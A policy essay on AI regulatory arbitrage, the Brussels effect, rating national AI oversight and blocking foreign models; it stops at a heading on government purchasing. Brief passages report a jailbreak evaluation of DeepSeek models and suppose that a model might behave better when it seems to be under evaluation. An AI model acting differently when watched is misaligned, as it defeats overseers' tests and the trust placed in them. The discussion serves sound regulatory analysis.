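Shipping is the classic example of moving a legal home. An owner in Greece can register a ship in Liberia or Panama for a fee, under what critics call a flag of convenience. The flag state is the main safety regulator of a ship at sea, so registering abroad changes the regulator while the owner, crew and routes stay the same. Countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports. European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982, and they grade flags by how often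 inspectors detain their ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest registries open to foreign owners, have done well in those grades, so a flag of convenience does not always mean lax oversight.

Moving its headquarters to a country with weaker rules would do little to help an AI company avoid the EU's AI Act. As Hajdari explains, the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU or whose outputs affect people there, wherever it is based. Moving would help more against rules on development itself, such as the licences for frontier training in the IAIO proposal. Such moves are therefore a bigger threat to that proposal than to most current European law.

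Clear cases of developers moving a training run to escape safety rules are hard to find, but this offers little reassurance because few governments have had such rules for long. Cases of developers going to a lenient country to publish model weights are also hard to find. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs from home. A developer might not need to move, since users can copy the files across borders, which makes the files hard to trace.

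The closest thing to a flag of convenience in AI is probably "Singapore washing". Tatlow and Feng, in *Explained*, describe it as a strategy in which mainland Chinese companies register in Singapore and obscure where their principals and funding come from. Companies do this mainly to escape distrust.

### Manus leaves China, and China objects

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, the start-up rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December.

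Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after Meta announced its purchase of Manus, and blocked the deal in April 2026 on national security grounds. By June, Meta had barred Manus from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026), and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, Manus said it was returning to independent operation. Some users stood to lose data they had generated since the purchase, which the company attributed to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

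Nothing in these reports suggests that Manus left China to avoid safety rules. A Singapore address probably made it more acceptable to foreign customers and buyers. A ship that changes its flag gets a new regulator, but China in effect kept a veto over the sale of Manus even though the company was registered abroad.

China has since made this kind of exit harder. New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026 (Lim and Loo, 2026, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*). Li (2026) reports in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that closer scrutiny of foreign capital is also pushing companies to unwind "red-chip" structures, the offshore ownership model behind many overseas listings of Chinese technology groups. To stop arbitrage, a government can therefore restrict companies' exit without waiting for other countries to refuse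 their products. But it will do so only if it wants them to stay, and China's stated concern was security, not AI safety.

### The race to the bottom, premise by premise

The fear behind much of this debate is that countries will compete for AI companies by cutting their safety rules. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules cost developers a lot.
2. A developer can escape that cost by moving, and moving is cheaper than complying.
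3. Governments want AI companies badly enough to relax rules to attract or keep them.
4. When one government relaxes its rules, others follow.

The first premise, that AI developers move to countries with weaker rules, has vocal supporters but little data behind it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could slow progress enough to harm national security. OpenAI would bear some of the compliance costs, so it has an obvious interest in making this argument. The paper rejects the idea that oversight must slow developers prohibitively.

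Cryptocurrency is a highly mobile industry. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, which are sales of new digital tokens, after American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017. People anywhere could buy the tokens online, so an issuer could shift its sale to Europe at little cost. A frontier AI developer would be harder to move because it has thousands of staff and contracts for chips and electricity. Moving also would not free it from rules that apply where it sells its products.

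There is better evidence that governments will relax rules than that developers will move. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's order of January 2025, which rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) suggests that the plan to delay key parts of the AI Act probably reflected fear that early, strict rules would put European firms at a further disadvantage. That delay became law in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It was also meant to give companies and regulators more time to prepare. Still, the episode suggests that fear of losing business can weaken rules before any developer leaves. If so, counting relocations would miss much of the effect.

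The last premise, that other countries follow when one loosens its rules, looks the least secure. The EU mostly postponed the duties in its AI rules rather than abolishing them. Lancieri and colleagues expect China to respond to American deregulation by tightening central control over data and models, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

### The Brussels effect

The rival theory holds that strict rules spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set standards for companies outside Europe. Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter (2026) summarise her five conditions for this effect in *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and stricter rules than other places. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules without losing the market, and unable to make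 separate versions of their products cheaply.

The effect is called *de facto* when companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, and *de jure* when other governments copy them. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* gives the cookie banner as an example of the de facto effect. Many websites ask every visitor for consent instead of building a separate process for Europeans.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the EU's AI rules would work this way. Their account of a company's choice comes down to two comparisons. Let E be the company's European profit before the costs of compliance, and C the cost of making a compliant product for Europe. For the rest of the world, the company can either keep a separate non-compliant version, at extra cost D, or sell the compliant one there too, at cost G. Then

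the company stays in the EU if E > C + the smaller of D and G

and it applies EU rules everywhere if, in addition, G < D.

Suppose E is 20 and C is 5. If keeping two versions means training two models, D might be 10 and G 4. The company then sells one compliant model worldwide and makes 11 from being in Europe. If it can satisfy the EU by switching off a feature for European users, D might be 1, and nobody outside Europe gets the compliant version. If C rises to 25, the company leaves. The size of D depends heavily on how early in development a rule applies. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split at a basic stage "early forking".

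They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and two of their estimates were around 20%. That seemed large enough to keep most big companies in the EU market. They tentatively predicted a *de facto* effect for parts of the draft AI Act, particularly for "high-risk" products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. Much of this prediction is still untested because the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

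The newest evidence that companies outside the EU choose to follow its AI Act is weaker than it sounds. Hajdari reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that 47% of those citing the Act are based outside the EU. But only 13% of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, so the 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Some of them probably have to follow the Act because they sell in Europe, although the article describes them as having no legal obligation. Citing a law in a disclosure is also much easier than changing a product.

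Outside AI, a survey by Kullas and colleagues found that over two-thirds of companies apply EU product standards when selling in other countries, though 70% considered this a disadvantage. The finding may apply less to AI, because a software company may find it easier than a machine maker to maintain two versions of a product.

Several later assessments doubt that the Brussels Effect extends to AI. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American firms changed only their services for Europe, as one would expect when D is small. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that many countries now want their own models and control over their own data, which makes a single global standard less attractive. Governments haven't copied the AI Act much either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites the legal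 scholar Ugo Pagallo, who blames the law's complexity. By contrast, the Eurasian Economic Union and its members have adopted 5,830 product standards identical to the EU's, according to research that Kullas and colleagues cite.

### Products that arrive late or not at all

Lancieri and colleagues model regulation as a game in which a government moves first. If it regulates, each company complies or evades. The government can then tolerate the evasion or enforce harder, for example by extending its law abroad, and companies may eventually withdraw from the market. In the published article, *AI regulation* (2025), they argue that governments must trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of splitting the market. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They draw their evidence from the history of fields such as privacy law and cloud computing, and do not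 measure how often AI companies comply, evade or withdraw.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, has the best figures on withdrawal. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. The effect on users was usually modest. The EU waited for the top-ranked model only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European developers could already build on that model through Anthropic's programming interface.

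GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, although its duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. Delays also became rarer, with none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. One would expect delays to become more common if strict rules were driving companies out for good.

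Some products outside that trend took much longer. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

Motives are hard to establish from public statements. In June 2026 Apple said that it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. Apple said that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. The Commission said that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, and that Apple alone had made the decision. Because companies gain from blaming the law and regulators gain from denying it, GovAI's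 count of 56 is best treated as a rough estimate.

A smaller market should have less influence over such decisions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that companies may leave the UK if it imposes requirements they don't already meet, and considers a Brussels effect more likely than a "London effect". Yet GovAI found fewer delays in the UK than in the EU, probably because EU regulators enforced similar data protection laws more aggressively and were slower to clarify them.

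### Chips, power, capital and staff

Rules are only one influence on where developers work, and probably not the main one for frontier models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese companies rent chips abroad because American controls limit what they can buy, not because they want lighter safety rules.

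Electricity also limits where developers can move. A leading chip from 2023 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Few places can supply that much at short notice, regardless of their AI laws.

Capital and staff also move for reasons other than weak rules. Manus found its buyer in the United States, which has light federal rules as well as capital, so the appeal of one is hard to separate from the appeal of the other. The movement of staff is a slightly better test. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The state tightly controls data and models there, so lax rules can hardly be what draws them.

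None of this measures how much each factor affects where developers locate. An outright ban on frontier training would surely affect that decision more than a requirement to file a safety report.

### Who can put pressure on whom

The small countries on aviation blacklists have few ways to retaliate, and when the EU bans one of their airlines, European passengers can usually choose another. A government that shut out the leading AI developers, which are American and Chinese, would deprive its own companies and researchers of tools they might not be able to replace.

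The targeted country can also retaliate. Kullas and colleagues recount that China blacklisted multinational companies that avoided goods from Xinjiang to comply with an EU supply-chain law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises the possibility that the Trump administration will treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

A developer's home country can also block foreign access to its models, whereas under an aviation blacklist the destination country excludes foreign airlines. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to AI models more than European regulation does, and cites the June 2026 export limits on Anthropic's models.

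The EU has more influence over AI companies than over their home governments. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of its AI code of practice to keep their access to the European market, according to the analysis that Hajdari reports. The US Congress has no such incentive to pass a federal AI law. Smaller countries have less leverage over companies than the EU does. If a company earns 20% of its profits in Europe, it will accept quite expensive rules before it leaves, but a country that provides 1% can impose rules that cost only a twentieth as much.

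## Who could rate a country's AI oversight, and would others rely on the rating?

Before a government can use market access to put pressure on a jurisdiction with weak oversight, it needs a rating that other governments believe. No such rating with real consequences exists for AI. Aviation is the best template for what a rating should measure, but other governments have a mixed record of acting on aviation ratings.

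### What an AI audit would have to measure

ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) defines safety oversight as a state's work to ensure that people and companies comply with its safety laws. Each of ICAO's eight critical elements of oversight has a fairly natural equivalent in AI.

| Critical element | AI equivalent | Where the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A statute that sets duties for developers and gives inspectors access to models, records and premises | Documents |
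| Regulations | Detailed rules on which models and uses are covered, and what testing and security they need | Documents |
| Agency | A regulator with money, defined functions and rules on conflicts of interest | Documents, then a visit |
| Staff | Evaluators and investigators with set qualifications and regular training | Mostly a visit |
| Guidance | Test methods and tools for the regulator's staff, and advice for companies | Mostly documents |
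| Licensing | Checks before a company trains or releases a covered model | Inspection of case files |
| Surveillance | Planned checks on companies and models after release | Inspection |
| Resolution of problems | Deadlines for fixing faults, backed by orders and penalties | Inspection |

The right-hand column adapts ICAO's practice. ICAO closes a finding without a visit only where the question doesn't require one, and most such questions are about laws, regulations, policies and procedures. It groups licensing, surveillance and resolution as "implementation" and calculates a separate score for that group.

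A review of documents alone can miss large differences in how well countries oversee aviation. In 2024, states in ICAO's Western and Central African region averaged 82.6% on having an aviation law, close to the 84.5% average in its European and North Atlantic region. On resolving safety problems, the African states averaged 35.7% and the European ones 70.5%.

For AI, an auditor could start by choosing a single model that the regulator had cleared. The auditor would ask for its file, interview the staff who had evaluated it, and repeat some of their tests. The auditor would then look for a case where the regulator had found a fault, and check whether the company had fixed it on time. This would take weeks per country, and companies would object to a foreign auditor reading the file.

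A harder problem is that AI lacks an agreed standard. ICAO compares a country's regulations with the detailed annexes to the Chicago Convention. Without something similar, an AI auditor could judge only how well a country enforces its own rules, so a country with a few trivial rules would score very well if it enforced them fully.

### South Korea's law against the eight elements

South Korea is a good test case because it has a general AI law in force. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

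South Korea would score well on law. Its *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* has articles on safety, transparency, investigations and fines (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The act puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which covers many uses, including medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan assessments (CSET translation, 2025).

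The regulations are less clear. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), gives the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, so the duties don't apply to it. Kang doesn't think this argument is certain to succeed, but lawyers could hardly advise a bank with confidence until the government rules it out.

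In South Korea, the agency is the Ministry of Science and ICT, supported by an AI Safety Institute that opened in November 2024. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, notes that by July the government had not yet dealt with the AI Policy Center that the act calls for. She also reports that lawmakers estimate 80–90% of the act concerns promoting the industry. An auditor would therefore want to know how the ministry handles conflicts between promoting AI companies and policing them.

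Staffing looks weak. The safety institute has six technical evaluators, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). These figures understate the total workforce because they leave out officials who enforce the act from inside the ministry, but six evaluators can't test many models in depth.

The ministry has published guidelines on five subjects and opened a help desk, which had received 461 online enquiries by September, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about transparency duties such as labelling AI output, and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact. An auditor could credit the ministry for the help desk while treating the questions as evidence that the rules are unclear.

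South Korea has almost no licensing for AI. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that companies decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm it. Developers of certain very large models must send the minister the results of their risk assessments, but they don't need a licence to train or release anything. This also makes surveillance harder. An aviation authority knows which companies to inspect because it has certified them, but the Korean ministry has no comparable list of AI companies.

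Surveillance and enforcement are mostly on hold because the ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Even afterwards, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that makes a trillion won a year. The ministry can also issue corrective orders, which may matter more to a large company than the fine.

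The final rating would depend heavily on whether the standard required licences. In an invented example, an auditor asks ten questions on each of the eight elements, and South Korea satisfies 35 of the 50 on the first five, two each on surveillance and resolution, and none on licensing. Its score would be 39 out of 80, or 49%. But ICAO leaves out questions that don't apply to a country, such as those on aircraft design where nobody builds aircraft. If the auditor likewise left out the licensing questions, the score would rise to 39 out of 70, or 56%. The IAIO proposal would require licences, so under its standard South Korea's lack of licensing would count as a failure.

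The grace period leaves an auditor in late 2026 with almost no enforcement record to examine, so the right grade for surveillance and resolution would be "not yet known". It would be unfair to treat the grace period as a refusal to enforce, because it is a reasonable way to introduce a new law.

### Who could do the auditing

An international body like ICAO would have the best claim to neutrality, but it would need a treaty or at least a large group of willing states. The regulator of a big market could rate foreign regulators by itself, as the FAA does. That would be quicker, but other countries could more easily dismiss the ratings as protectionism. Governments could also send experts to assess each other's oversight, as they already do for money-laundering controls.

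All three would compete for the same few specialists. Of the three countries that Edaily compares, Britain has the most evaluators at its institute, but testing a model is a different job from auditing a foreign ministry. The number of audits would be manageable at first, because an AI auditor could start with the handful of countries that host frontier developers, while ICAO has to cover nearly every country. But those host countries are also the best able to refuse a visit.

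### Thailand in 2015: one finding, four responses

Even a respected auditor can't make other governments all respond the same way. ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and decided on 20 March that it had a significant safety concern. It told governments but did not immediately make the decision public, according to The Jakarta Post (2015). Within about a week, Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand, and South Korea was considering similar measures. Existing flights continued.

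Both countries had already barred Thai charter flights after an early warning from ICAO. SCB EIC, the research arm of a Thai bank, reports that they then lifted those bans temporarily for April and May, Thailand's busy travel season. The risk can't have seemed very urgent to them if they accepted it during the holidays, so commercial pressure probably affected how they used the finding.

The United States reassessed Thailand itself in July and downgraded it to Category 2 in December, according to an FAA statement that HeliHub (2015) reprinted. The freeze on new American routes had almost no effect on Thai airlines at first, because Thai Airways had ended its last American route in late October, as ch-aviation reports, and no other Thai airline flew to the United States.

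The EU declined to impose a ban that same month, according to 50 Sky Shades' *Thai Airlines Spared European Ban* (2015). European decisions had tended to follow American ones, SCB EIC (2015) notes. In 2007, for example, the EU banned Indonesian airlines two months after the FAA downgraded Indonesia. But a European audit of Thailand had produced positive results. A ban would also have been disruptive, since Thai Airways provided 1.6 million of the 5.6 million seats a year between Thailand and Europe (SCB EIC, 2015). It is unclear from the evidence how much each consideration mattered.

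The four governments agreed on ICAO's standards and had access to the same finding. Japan and South Korea relied on it almost directly, while it prompted the United States and the EU to make their own assessments, which reached different conclusions. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until 2025. Regulators would probably treat an AI rating the same way, with smaller ones relying on it and larger ones repeating the work.

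Rating other countries can also provoke a response from them. After the FAA downgraded India in 2014, Indian authorities imposed extra safety checks on American-registered aircraft. NBAA (2015), the American business aviation association, warned its members to expect similar checks in Thailand.

### The 737 MAX and the end of automatic deference

In the Thai case, governments distrusted a regulator that had received a bad rating. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that they can also quickly stop deferring to a regulator with an excellent reputation.

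When a manufacturer designs a new airliner, its home authority does most of the safety assessment. Other authorities usually accept the result after checking selected features, because repeating the whole assessment would take years. For the 737 MAX, the home authority was the FAA, which had delegated many checks to Boeing employees.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA was still saying it had no basis to ground the MAX, and did so only on 13 March, after most of the world had acted.

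Other regulators remained unwilling to defer to the FAA long after those two days. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, but the European authority did its own review and test flights and waited until January 2021, and China took even longer. The European authority also set its own conditions, including limits on using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

Foreign regulators, however, withdrew their trust from only one US decision about one product. They did not declare the United States a weak jurisdiction or ban its airlines. That response is more useful than changing a country's overall rating, and a system for rating AI oversight should allow for it. A country might deserve a good overall rating even though its regulator has made a serious mistake about a particular model. Regulators abroad would then need enough expertise to notice the mistake, and six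 evaluators may not be enough.

### Nearer precedents in data protection and AI testing

Governments already accept, or at least use, foreign assessments in areas closer to AI. These arrangements differ in what they rate.

| Arrangement | What gets rated | Who does the rating | What a good result allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data-protection adequacy | A country, or a scheme within it | European Commission, subject to the EU's court | Sending personal data there without special safeguards |
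| Article 39 of the EU AI Act | A laboratory or other assessor | EU authorities, under an agreement with its home country | Certifying certain AI systems for the EU market |
| Joint testing by national institutes | A model | Several governments' evaluators | Nothing automatically |
| US evaluations of Chinese models | A model | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing automatically |

An EU adequacy decision is the closest of these to an oversight rating. Under the GDPR, the European Commission examines a country's laws, its data-protection authority and the remedies available to individuals. If it finds the protection adequate, companies can send personal data there almost as if the country were in the EU. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years.

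South Korea's experience shows how the EU's data-protection adequacy decisions can encourage reform. Its early talks with the European Commission stalled, partly because its data-protection authority lacked sufficient independence and powers. South Korea strengthened the authority in 2020 and obtained an adequacy decision in December 2021. It had domestic reasons for the reform, but access to European data was another reason. Supporters of AI ratings hope for roughly the same effect.

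The American experience is less encouraging. The Commission approved schemes under which American companies promised to follow certain privacy principles, but it never found the United States as a whole adequate. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first scheme, Safe Harbour, in October 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. The main problem was that the limits on American intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data, and the remedies available to Europeans, were not "essentially equivalent" to those in the EU. Thousands of companies had relied on Privacy Shield, and the court gave them no transition period.

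The Commission approved a third scheme in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. This history could be seen as a success for independent review, since the Court of Justice twice corrected a rating that was too generous. But it also suggests that the Commission finds it hard to give a bad rating to a country that does so much business with Europe. An AI rating body would face the same temptation to be generous, and without a court above it, nobody could overrule its ratings.

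The court objected to government surveillance, which no company's privacy promise could fix. Similarly, a country might supervise its AI developers well while its intelligence agencies have access to everything users type into those developers' models. It is hard to decide whether that should lower the country's oversight rating, because the question is partly about users' safety and partly about whether the country is a rival.

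Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessors outside the EU check AI systems against EU requirements without the EU having to rate their home countries. The home country must have an agreement with the EU, and the assessor must meet standards equivalent to those for European assessors. A laboratory in Seoul could then certify a product for sale in the EU. It would be applying EU law, so its approval would not show how good Korean regulation is.

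The provision has a narrow reach because the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves and doesn't require outside certification for general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so there is little experience to judge the provision by.

National AI safety and security institutes have gone further in testing models together. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A wider network, which includes South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the EU, has run exercises in which several institutes test the same model. They learned early that small differences in method, such as the wording of a prompt, could change the results, so institutes need to agree on methods before they can rely on each other's scores. So far they have mostly been learning how to test, and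 a good result in one country doesn't give a model access to another.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models from a rival country, publishing an evaluation of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre could run these tests on its own computers, without China's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

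Those figures are useful to anyone choosing a model. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI and administers export controls against China. The centre's evaluation also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. That count may matter to buyers, but it doesn't measure how well a model resists misuse or how well China regulates AI. Foreign governments would find the results more persuasive if another institute reproduced them, which is possible because the models' weights are published.

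### Testing models instead of rating states

The DeepSeek evaluation suggests that governments could take the simpler approach of testing the models themselves. A government worried that a model could help someone attack a power grid can test for that, whatever the developer's nationality. Only a few companies build frontier models, so evaluators could test all the leading ones. They would have results in weeks, without having to inspect a foreign ministry. Like private certification, testing would also avoid penalizing careful companies for their country's poor regulation.

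Testing models also avoids some of the awkwardness of grading powerful countries. China is unlikely to invite American auditors to inspect its regulators, but it can't stop them from testing a model that anyone can download. Evaluators of hosted models depend more on the provider, which can limit their access or give them a different version from the one customers use.

Testing a model shows how it behaves at one moment, but not how anyone will supervise the company afterwards. Jeong Jun-hwa of South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, also quoted by 김, points out that a model may have no fault when it is supplied and develop one through later training or updates. The provider may also connect it to new tools, so that a model that could only write an email can then send ten thousand. Some of the most important risks lie outside the released model, and testing it can't establish whether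 the company protects its weights from thieves, reports accidents, or uses a more dangerous model internally.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions, but they polluted far more on the road. An AI model might similarly behave better when it appears to be under evaluation, whether or not its developer intended this.

More testing would answer part of this objection. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology policy think tank, recommends that the law authorise the Korean safety institute to test models after deployment, monitor incidents and publish its findings. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute decided in June to start gradually publishing evaluations it had kept private since 2024. Repeated tests could catch a model that gets worse after an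 update, but they couldn't detect poor security or a dangerous model that the company never releases. Finding those problems requires someone to inspect the company, and foreign governments need a way to judge how good that inspector is.

Direct testing is a better investment than ratings for now. It can use existing institutes, and few AI regulators have done enough for anyone to rate more than their laws. Ratings will become more informative as regulators build a record of investigations and corrections. In South Korea, regulators can't start building that record in earnest until the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest.

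## Where can a country stop a foreign AI model?

A government that distrusts another country's oversight needs somewhere to turn that country's products away. Aviation regulators can turn aircraft away at borders and runways. AI models reach users by several routes, and a government can close some of them, but no single point of entry exists that every model must pass through.

### An airliner and a model, from origin to user

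Suppose an airline on the EU's blacklist wants to fly to Brussels, and a company in Brussels wants to use Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July 2026.

| Stage | Who could stop the airliner | Who could stop the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving home | Its own aviation authority, by suspending its certificate | The Chinese government, by forbidding the release |
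| Travelling | Any country on the route, by closing its airspace | The website that hosts the weights, until others have copied them |
| Arriving | Belgium, by refusing permission to land | Internet providers, by blocking that website |
| Operating | Inspectors at the airport, by holding the aircraft | A cloud company, if the user rents its computers |
| Reaching customers | Travel agents, by not selling tickets | App stores and buyers, if they know which model a product contains |

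A country can keep an aircraft out with one refusal because the aircraft is a single object. But once an AI model is public, people can copy it, so removing one copy leaves all the others.

Copying is also quick. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one portable drive and would take about three hours to download over an office connection of one gigabit a second.

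Running the model is harder. Holding 1.4 terabytes in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most users of the largest models have to rent computers. Smaller models run on a laptop, so their users don't have to rent.

A hosted model is easier to stop, because the provider can refuse customers from a particular country and that country can block the connection. Users can still evade these restrictions. Leading American providers do not serve China, yet three US security agencies found that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (small chunks of text) from American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks that disguised where the requests came from.

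The developer's home government is in the best position to stop an open-weight model, because it can act before the weights are released. China has had good reasons not to. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* lists some of them: open release puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and helps start-ups get investors' attention. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but that would affect only future releases, because nobody can recall a model that is already out, such as Kimi K3.

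### Network blocking

China has the most complete system for keeping foreign models out. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. The national internet filter, which predates these rules, keeps out ChatGPT and most other American chatbots. Some people get around the filter with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection leads, but the general public mostly uses Chinese products.

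China's internet filter has done much less to stop model weights. China has blocked Hugging Face, the largest repository of open-weight models, since 2023, but Chinese websites host copies of the popular ones. In 2024, researchers, including some from the Chinese army's main research academy, described a military chatbot they had built from Meta's open-weight model Llama, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

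The Chinese authorities probably did not want to stop those researchers. The registration rules cover services offered to the public and exempt internal research. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China actively tries to acquire American AI technology despite banning the models. China's experience therefore shows that a determined state can keep foreign chatbots away from most of its population, but not whether it could keep foreign model weights away from its own engineers.

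Democracies also order internet providers to block some websites, such as those offering pirated films. These blocks are easy to avoid with a VPN, and few democracies would accept a filter as broad as China's to enforce them.

### App stores

Most people install phone apps through Apple or Google, so a regulator can keep an app from much of the public by persuading those two companies to stop offering it. Three countries tried this with DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025, with different results.

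Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website stayed reachable at least at first. The same authority had taken similar action against ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, made changes and returned within about a month, presumably because it wanted the Italian market.

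Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its apps from German stores or make its transfers of data to China lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act required the two American companies to review her report but let them decide whether to remove the apps.

South Korea had the clearest success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. The company then changed its privacy policy and resumed downloads in April. This is close to how an aviation blacklist should work, with a specific fault, a penalty and a way to regain access.

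All three regulators were concerned with how DeepSeek handled personal data, and none tried to stop the model itself. A company in Berlin could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own server without sending any data to China.

### Repositories and cloud hosts

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could try to make it remove Chinese models. Developers could then turn to ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba, or share files directly. Withdrawing a model also achieves little once users have copied it. In April 2024, Microsoft took down the open-weight model WizardLM-2 shortly after releasing it, because the developers had missed a required test for toxic output. Users who had already made copies put them back online.

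Cloud companies have more control, at least over models too large to run on an ordinary office's computers. A government could easily make them drop Chinese models from the catalogues they offer customers, but it would be much harder to make them find Chinese models that customers have installed themselves, since cloud companies normally don't look at what their customers run. No government seems to have ordered a general removal of foreign open-weight models from commercial clouds, so the approach is untested. An order would also apply only to clouds within that government's jurisdiction.

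### Government purchasing

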